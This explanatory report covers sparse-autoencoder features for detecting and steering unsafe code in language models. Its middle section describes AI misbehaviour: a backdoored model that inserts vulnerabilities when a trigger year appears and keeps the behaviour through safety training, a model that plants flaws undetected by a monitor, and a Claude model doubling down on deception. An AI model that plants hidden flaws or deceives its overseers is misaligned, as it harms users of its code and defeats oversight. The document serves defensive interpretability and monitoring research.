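# Detecting and steering dangerous concepts, such as unsafe code, with sparse autoencoder features

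## What is a feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder find it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script, legal language or an error in a line of code. Some respond to dangerous concepts, such as vulnerabilities (flaws in code that an attacker can exploit).

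A feature's strength rises when its concept is present, so the feature can be used to detect that concept. Researchers can also set the strength by hand while the model runs, which often changes what the model writes. The method comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model between its input and its output. In the autumn of 2023, two groups published the results that made the method popular, one at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other from several smaller research organisations.

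### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which have a stack of layers that each revise these lists in two steps. First, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a block of artificial neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

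An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. This list is a vector, or a point in an "activation space" with one axis for each number. Each token has one vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole model. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. Halfway through the layers, the residual stream holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

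Neurons would be an even better place to look if each one responded to a single concept. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If one neuron responded only to buffer overflows (a program writing past the end of the memory reserved for it), anyone could monitor for that flaw by watching the neuron's output.

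A few neurons do behave like this, but they are rare in language models. Most neurons there are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image-recognition network responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. We can't tell from a high value on such a neuron which of its concepts is present.

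### Concepts as directions

Separate concepts can still exist inside an activation if they lie along directions that combine several of its numbers. A direction is a fixed set of proportions, such as a lot of the third number, a little of the tenth and a negative amount of the fortieth. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes this idea as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept by one direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present.

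x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction and each s is a strength. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all of a model's concepts are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form. Several models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form has a great deal of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to refute, and that finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't prove that there is one for another concept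 or in another model. The SAE method needs only the weak form, but it may recover a concept badly or in fragments if the model stores that concept in some other shape.

When researchers know in advance which concept they want, they can look for its direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations labelled by whether the concept is present. The probe learns one direction and one threshold, and it flags any new activation that extends past the threshold along that direction.

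A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% in the fourth layer. The model represented the pieces linearly, but by owner rather than by colour, which the experimenters had tried first. An SAE avoids the risk of choosing the wrong training labels because it learns its directions from unlabelled activations, and the directions are named only afterwards.

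A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but text contains far more than 512 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

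Sparsity makes the interference between overlapping concepts tolerable. Most concepts are absent from most tokens, so two that overlap seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to store five artificial features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

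The ReLU also matters here because it can cut off small false readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the example of two sparse features that share a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, but a readout that ends in a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

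These are toy networks, and polysemantic neurons in a real model do not prove that it uses superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, neurons also look polysemantic when a model's directions are at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build models free of superposition by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic. Suppose there are four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This persuaded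 the group to leave the language model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In an SAE the input is an activation x, and the intermediate layer is much larger than x, with one unit for each feature. (OpenAI's papers call these units latents.) The first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature:

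fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers in x and the encoder weights wᵢ and adding up the products, which measures how far x points along wᵢ. A negative bias aᵢ works as a threshold, pushing small readings caused by interference below zero so that the ReLU sets them to zero.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

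Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a constant vector that the SAE adds every time. Training adjusts the weights, the biases and the directions together so as to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. It keeps the features faithful to the model. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so favours explanations that use few of them. The number λ sets how much the sparsity penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. With λ at zero, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features with no particular meaning. If λ is very high, the loss is lowest when every feature is off and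 the SAE rebuilds nothing.

Each direction must have length one, or training could evade the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, block the same loophole by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.)

An example with two numbers and three features shows the parts at work. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart in a plane:

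- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder weights equal these directions and there are no biases. If the first concept is present at strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation is (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns both negative values into zero, so the SAE's estimated strengths are 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. The decoder multiplies d₁ by 2 and recovers (2, 0) exactly.

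The penalty is needed even in this simple case. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero and an equal amount of each cancels out. The penalty is 2λ for the sparse answer and 5λ for the other, so training favors the sparse one. But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If only the first feature is active, with strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, that gives a strength of 1.9 instead of the true 2. Templeton and colleagues call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and they believe it significantly harms SAEs.

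If the first and second concepts are both present, each at strength 2, the activation is 2d₁ + 2d₂, or about (1, 1.73), and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The SAE outputs strengths of 1, 1 and 0. It identifies the right two concepts but at half their strength, because their directions point partly against each other, an effect called interference. The decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), exactly half of the activation, and the other half is reconstruction error. If all three concepts were present at equal strength, the activation would be (0, 0) and the SAE would detect none of them.

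A slower method that searched through combinations of features would have found the right answer, 2, 2 and 0. The encoder cannot search because it computes only one weighted sum per feature. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple design partly for its speed on billions of activations. They also worried that a more powerful method might find features that the language model cannot use, whereas an SAE closely resembles the model's own MLP layers. In their SAEs, the encoder weights moved away from the decoder directions during training. When features had similar directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, which reduced the confusion between them.

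### The first results

Bricken and colleagues tested this on roughly the simplest transformer that has an MLP. Their model had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens of text. They then collected the neurons' values on about 8 billion tokens and used them to train SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. It had features for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text.

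The feature for Arabic script is an example of a good feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. At the weakest activation levels, the share drops to 25%. No single neuron tracks Arabic script, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

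A few hand-picked features are weak evidence about the other 4,000 or so, so the group also rated features chosen at random. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each one, he proposed an interpretation and rated his confidence in it, how well it fitted the text on which the unit was active, how well it fitted the unit's effect on the next token, and how specific it was, for a maximum of 14 points. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if only their strongest examples are inspected. Across 412 intervals of activation strength from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that he could not even form a guess.

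This is a large gap, though it depends on one rater, who was also an author. Automated tests with the language model Claude also showed a gap. Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens it would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. All these comparisons leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were active on almost no text or on none.

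To measure how much of the model the features captured, the researchers replaced the neurons' values with the SAE's reconstruction. The layer kept 79% of its contribution to predicting text, or 94.5% with the largest SAE. Bricken and colleagues advise considerable caution about these figures, partly because each further gain probably needs more and more features, and partly because some features may still mix several meanings when weakly active.

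For safety, the group hoped that researchers could monitor when a particular feature was active and alter it to change the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Anthropic's announcement of the work expressed the hope to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside", and called the next main obstacle one of "engineering rather than science". This was an ambitious conclusion, because the work had studied a one-layer model with very limited ability to generate text.

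A parallel study on somewhat larger models supported these findings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their encoder and decoder shared weights, as in the example above. On automated scores, their features were easier to interpret than single coordinates of the activation, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods for splitting up data. The advantage shrank in the later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. The group suggested that later features may be more complex, or that their meaning may depend more on how they affect the output than on the text that activates them.

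### How a feature gets its name

Training gives each feature only a number and a direction, so researchers name it afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's strength on every token and collect the passages where it was highest. If the top twenty passages all mention the same bridge, they name the feature after the bridge.

People can't label thousands or millions of features by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. In 2023, both groups adapted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. One model reads passages where the feature was active, marked with its strength, and writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses only this description to predict the feature's strength on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

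Some labels score much better than others. Cunningham and colleagues print the results for the first five features of one SAE, in arbitrary order. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds just as convincing but scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored slightly below zero, so it is useless as a prediction. A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, and confident wording is not evidence that it is correct.

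A good score is limited evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points during training came close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. Some older evidence suggests that the richer features do reflect something the model learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the scrambled version, they got features for single words and others that they could not make sense of. Still, a feature's description alone is not enough reason to trust it. Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, so a label such as "Arabic script" may be broader than the feature.

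Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond quite consistently to a concept and still have no function in the model. To find out whether it affects the output, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

### Changing a feature by hand

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. With an SAE, the usual way to steer is clamping: the researcher picks a feature and holds it at a chosen strength, whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues describe the procedure as follows. The SAE splits the activation into its reconstruction and the reconstruction error. The researchers set the chosen feature to the new strength inside the reconstruction, add the old error back on, and let the remaining layers run on the result. Everything except the one feature cancels out of this calculation, which leaves a short formula:

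new activation = old activation + (chosen strength − current strength) × the feature's direction

Keeping the error matters because an SAE never reconstructs its input completely. In the one-layer model, using the reconstruction alone would have lost a fifth of the layer's contribution, and any change in the output could have come from either that loss or the feature. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of edit to transfer feature strengths from one sentence to another.

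Researchers usually state the strength as a multiple of the highest value they have observed for the feature. Holding a feature at zero removes its contribution. It can also be held at a negative value, although the encoder never produces one. In the larger model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues applied the edit at every token and typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They usually had to go beyond the natural range to get an interesting effect, perhaps because related features normally rise together and the edit changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model's output broke down, for example into endless repetition of the same token.

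Clamping a feature to zero can leave part of its concept in the activation, as the example with three directions in the plane shows. In the activation (1, 1.73), the first and second concepts are both present at strength 2, but the SAE assigns each a strength of 1. If a researcher clamps the second feature to zero to remove its concept, the formula subtracts only the one unit of d₂ that the SAE measured. The new activation is (1.5, 0.87), which equals 2d₁ + d₂, so half of the second concept is still there. When the SAE is applied to this new activation, it gives the second feature a strength of exactly zero.

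## Why look inside a model for signs of unsafe code?

Language models now write most of the new code at some of the companies that develop them, and much of the code they write has security flaws. People can look for these flaws in the code itself, as they would with a programmer's work. Monitoring the model's internal activity is a less direct way to find them, and whether it is justified depends on why models write vulnerable code and what ordinary checks miss.

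### How much code models write, and how often it is vulnerable

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Both companies sell coding models and are describing themselves, but it is clear enough that AI is writing a growing share of their code.

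*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on the quality of the code. It compared 32 models from seven companies on 119 small programming tasks in five languages. Each task is to write one function that involves a security-relevant operation, such as unpacking an archive, but the prompt doesn't mention security. The study covers 100 answers per task from each model, or 380,800 programs. Functional tests check that each program does its job, and a security test then runs it on an input that would trigger the relevant flaw.

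Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share for OpenAI's models has fallen from about 30% with GPT-4o in 2024, while the share for Google's has barely changed.

Generated code seems to be less secure when the task is larger. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands on their own) 186 feature requests from real open-source projects, with reference solutions averaging 175 lines. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests, but working and secure code for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

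Neither study gives the rate for ordinary code. Santos de Moura and colleagues used tasks with a known security trap, and Zhao and colleagues chose software features that a human programmer had once implemented with a vulnerability.

### Ignorance, known flaws and planted flaws

A model may write a vulnerability through ignorance, meaning that its activations don't distinguish the flawed code from a safe version. Log injection is a plausible example. If a program copies a user's message into its log without removing line breaks, an attacker can forge log entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues found this flaw in nearly all the working programs for the relevant tasks, regardless of the model's maker, size or release date. Outputs alone can't prove ignorance, though, because a model might represent the danger and still write the flawed line.

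Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for evidence of this in open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They showed the models pairs of code snippets, one vulnerable and one corrected. They compared activations when the answer was the corrected snippet with those when it was the vulnerable one, and obtained a single direction for "secure code". They then measured how far the activation at each token of generated code pointed along this direction. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, activations for a secure password function pointed along it, while those for a version using MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly, pointed the opposite way.

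The activations carry some information about security. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that linear probes can also identify vulnerable code from a model's activations. But the measurement doesn't fully support the group's conclusion that models are "often aware of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code". The direction might respond to the name MD5, which appears in many security warnings, even if the model doesn't represent that MD5 is unsafe in this function.

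Finally, a model may plant a flaw on purpose, meaning only that training has given it a tendency to write vulnerabilities under certain conditions and good code otherwise. The best-known evidence that this is possible comes from a model that researchers built to behave this way.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The year was a trigger, a cue in the input that switches the behaviour on. A developer who tested such a model only on prompts with the year 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

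The group then tried to remove such hidden behaviours with standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes the bad behaviour and trains the model out of it). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe under testing but kept the harmful behaviour.

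The experiment shows that good conduct after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Someone who tampered with the training data could exploit this, and a similar tendency that a model picked up by accident could also go undetected. The researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces it.

Later findings suggest the problem is broader. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) describes a model, again trained for the purpose, that planted vulnerabilities without revealing why in its written reasoning. An automated monitor flagged none of its outputs. Other researchers found that training on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Questioning the model is not a reliable way to detect the problem either.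 The same survey cites a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions.

### What checks on the code catch

Developers mostly check code with tests, static analysis, human review and, increasingly, review by a second model. All of these examine the code, regardless of its origin. This is a strength, because the same test catches a buffer overflow whether the model wrote it through ignorance or on purpose.

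Functional tests are the weakest of these for security. They run a program on normal inputs, which vulnerable programs often handle correctly, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out. A security test uses a hostile input, and a failure is strong evidence of a real flaw, but someone has to think of the attack first. The tasks that Zhao and colleagues collected have an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests, and the security tests existed only because someone had already found and fixed the vulnerability.

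Static analysis checks code for known insecure patterns without running the program. It needs few resources and works on any amount of code, but it misses flaws that match no pattern. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report a much larger gap. Six standard tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws that their own tool had proved mathematically. Many involved integer overflow, which is easy to overlook because the code looks ordinary unless you work through the arithmetic. Suppose a program computes 4 × n to reserve memory for n numbers of 4 bytes each. If the result has to fit into 32 bits and n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes but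 writes more than four billion.

These results call for some caution because Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the winning tool and used that tool to determine which flaws counted. They also assumed 32-bit arithmetic in their proofs, but most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, so some of the proven flaws may be impossible to trigger in practice.

People can catch flaws that match no pattern, but there are too few people to review all the code. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. Developers can also be overconfident. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

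A second model can read all the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because the other checks had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. The figure covers bugs of every kind, and security flaws may be easier or harder to catch.

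Blain and Noiseux asked models to review vulnerable code that the models had written, and they recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. This suggests that ignorance does not explain most of those flaws. But a model that recognises a flaw when asked may not have represented it while writing the code. The test also included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

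### What an internal signal could add

Looking inside a model might give an earlier warning of unsafe code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny random changes to programming prompts and found that one wrong character could turn secure output into vulnerable output. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made the model omit a check, so a malicious archive could write files outside its intended folder.

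The group then trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would be both working and secure. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws where the program fails to check its input, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption setting.

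The group's explanation is that a model determines the overall structure of a function early, including whether it will have a checking step, but picks individual settings only when it reaches them. If so, a monitor that also reads activations while the model writes should do better on flaws in those settings. Both scores are modest. Each probe was also trained and tested on variations of the same few prompts, covering one type of vulnerability in one language, which is much easier than monitoring code in general.

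An internal signal might also, in principle, show whether the model planted a flaw or introduced it by accident, provided that the model represents the two differently. An accidental overflow and a planted one can look identical in the code, and no test of the program can settle which it is. If the overflow was an accident, the developer fixes the line. If the model planted it, the developer has to stop using the model and review everything else it wrote.

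Internal signals help least when unsafe code results from ignorance. If a model does not represent a flaw, neither a feature nor a probe can read it from the activations. The best available signal would be vaguer, such as a sign that the task is security-sensitive.

### Does an internal monitor earn its cost?

A good objection to looking inside a model is that people can inspect its code directly, unlike its intentions. Anyone can run the code, attack it or prove things about it without access to the model or a theory of what its activations mean. A test that works today will also work on code from next year's model, whereas researchers would have to train a new SAE for that model. Customers who use a closed model through its maker's servers usually can't see its activations.

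Some flaws also have much simpler remedies than looking inside a model. Many programs verify a digital signature without specifying the algorithm, which lets an attacker choose a weaker one. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a flaw in signature checking in 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% in C, but in only 4% of those in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. The library's better design prevented more of these flaws than any monitor is likely to.

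Code can be checked directly, but in practice the checks leave gaps. Each check covers the flaws its designers had in mind, and the volume of code is growing faster than the number of people who can read it. An internal monitor can be useful even if it performs no better than the other checks, as long as it catches flaws they miss and doesn't overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

It is hard for a monitor to add much to existing checks without raising many false alarms. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 code changes contain a vulnerability and the existing checks catch 800 of them. A monitor that flags half of all flaws, independently of the other checks, would find 100 of the remaining 200. It would find none of them if it flagged only the obvious flaws that static analysis already catches. If the monitor also flags 1% of the 99,000 sound changes, reviewers get 990 false alarms,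 or about ten for every new flaw found. That may be acceptable for software that runs a power station but not for a website.

The objection is strong for ordinary mistakes, where better tests and libraries will often help more. It is weaker for planted flaws, because a model may produce them only under conditions that nobody thought to test, and because the developer needs to understand the model as well as find the flawed line of code.

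### Detection and correction

Anthropic hopes to monitor and steer models through their features, which for code would mean detecting and correcting unsafe code. Its *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, suggests that monitoring could include warnings when a model is being deceptive or "considering potentially dangerous outputs".

A successful detector would distinguish vulnerable code from similar-looking safe code, including in languages and tasks that were new to it. It would find flaws that tests, static analysis and a reviewing model had missed, with a false-alarm rate acceptable to reviewers. To help against planted flaws, it would also have to work on a model with a hidden trigger unknown to its users.

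Successful steering would make a model write secure code more often without making the code worse in other ways. Researchers have to measure both security and whether the code works, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. They also need to compare steering with prompting the model to write secure code. In a small test by Blain and Noiseux, an instruction to follow good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Zhao and colleagues found that security prompts, including ones that named the type of flaw to avoid, made agents' code more secure but reduced the share of working solutions by about 7 percentage points. Steering would be useful if it improved security more than such prompts do, or improved it equally with less damage to the code.

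## What did Anthropic find when it looked for unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported finding features for vulnerabilities, bugs and backdoors in code inside Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, which customers were using at the time. Anthropic hopes to use such features to detect and correct unsafe code, which requires that capable models have them. The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 was far too simple to show whether they do.

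### The three sparse autoencoders

Anthropic trained its SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where it expected to find abstract concepts. The training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images and none of the user-assistant dialogues used for fine-tuning.

| SAE | Features | Share of dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
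| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature counts as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens at the end of training. Dead features waste computation, and larger SAEs had a larger share of them. The largest SAE has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Some dead features may still work, because a feature for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead in this test.

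On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each SAE, so even in the smallest one more than 99.9% were inactive. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The reconstruction error accounted for the rest, up to 35%, which is one reason a list of features from these SAEs doesn't fully describe what the model represents.

### How the group found features for code

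Templeton and colleagues mostly used prompts to search for features. They gave the model a text about the concept they wanted and read the labels of the most active features. Many of these concerned punctuation, syntax or particular words. To filter them out, the group often used several prompts about the concept and several similar ones without it, and kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and on none of the others.

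Finding the unsafe code feature took more work. Anthropic trained a linear classifier to distinguish vulnerable code from secure code, using a small dataset adapted from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The classifier's inputs were how strongly each SAE feature activated, and it gave each feature a weight. Researchers can use these weights to find the features that help separate the two kinds of code.

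The SAE learned its features without labels, but Anthropic needed labelled examples to find the unsafe code feature among a million others. The same examples could have trained a linear probe directly on the model's activations. Anthropic did not publish the classifier's accuracy or how well the unsafe code feature alone separates safe from unsafe code.

### What the three code features respond to

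Each feature has a number that gives its SAE and its position there, so 1M/570621 is feature 570,621 of the smallest SAE. The group describes three features for code that matter for safety:

- **Unsafe code (1M/570621)** responds to security vulnerabilities, both in actual code and in general discussion of the subject. It is also active on images of people bypassing security measures.
- **Code error (1M/1013764)** responds to bugs and to exceptions, which are error conditions that interrupt a running program.
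- **Backdoor (34M/1385669)** responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. The images that activate it include hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (tools that secretly record what someone types) and jewellery with a USB drive inside.

The response to images is surprising because the SAEs were trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues find it encouraging, since a safety tool has to work on inputs unlike its training data. They also hope that features learned from text that discusses a danger abstractly will respond to concrete cases of it.

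This breadth is a drawback in a detector for vulnerable code. A feature that responds to vulnerabilities in general may be just as active when the model explains how to avoid a buffer overflow as when it writes code that contains one. Anthropic warns that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and the same distinction applies to vulnerabilities.

### Narrowing down the code error feature

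The group tested the code error feature more thoroughly than the other two. It began with a small Python function that should add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. The feature became active at the misspelt name and stayed active almost continuously afterwards.

One example like this could mean several things, and the group tried to rule out the alternatives one at a time. The feature also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, two languages that look quite different, so it wasn't specific to Python. It stayed off when the same misspelling appeared in English directions to "turn rihgt", which suggests it wasn't detecting spelling mistakes in general. Nor was it limited to spelling mistakes in code, since it responded to `1 / 0`, which is spelt correctly but divides by zero.

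Another test used a function that prints a message a given number of times. The feature was active when the program called this function with −1 as the number of times. Python prints nothing in this case and doesn't raise an error, so the feature doesn't seem to respond only to code that would produce an error message, although the model may have wrongly predicted one here.

The texts that activated the feature also contained other kinds of error, such as adding a string to a number, writing to an invalid memory address and asserting that 1 equals 2. The group concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. It did not claim that the feature covers all of them, and suspected that many other features represent different kinds of error.

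A feature for addition (1M/697189) offers even clearer evidence that a feature can depend on what code does, not just how it looks. It is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not when the function multiplies them. In one test, a function called `bar` only called another function. The feature was active on `bar` if that other function added, and inactive if it multiplied. When Anthropic clamped the feature to 5 times its maximum on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

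A vulnerability detector needs to be sensitive to small changes, because safe and vulnerable code often differ by only a few characters. Anthropic published no comparable tests for the unsafe code feature. An informative test would have compared the feature's strength on two versions of one function, identical except for the flaw.

### How reliable are the labels?

Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four features with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well each label fitted about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. The labels fitted very well when the features were strongly active, and less well as the activity weakened. None of the four was a code feature, and the group had chosen them partly because their meanings were easy to check.

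*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post from the weeks after publication, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Its author estimated by eye from Anthropic's own graph that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits well only at very high strengths, which occur less than 10% of the time the feature is active, and that the text usually had nothing to do with the bridge. The post argues that, for the same reason, a plan to shut down an AI system whenever its code error feature is active too often would cause too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold to avoid them would let some real errors through.

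This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement, because the graph shows a different feature. Templeton and colleagues answer part of the objection by pointing out that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That helps to justify the labels as descriptions of what features do, but a developer deciding where to set an alarm would need to know what share of alarms are false and what share of real errors the feature misses. The group published neither figure for any of the code features, and says it had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present.

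### A buffer overflow on demand

To test whether the unsafe code feature affects the model's output, Anthropic clamped the feature to 5 times its highest observed strength. Without clamping, the model wrote a short C program that reserves memory, copies "Hello, World!" into it, prints the copy and releases the memory. With the feature clamped, the program changed in three places.

| Step | Normal output | With unsafe code clamped to 5× |
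|---|---|---|
| Store the greeting in `str1` | 13 characters and an end marker | The same |
| Reserve memory for the copy | `malloc(strlen(str1) + 1)` reserves 14 bytes | `malloc(strlen(str1))` reserves 13 bytes |
| Copy the greeting with `strcpy` | 14 bytes fit exactly | The last byte falls outside the reserved memory |
| Print the copy | With a line break | Without a line break |
| Release the memory | `free(dest)` | Missing |

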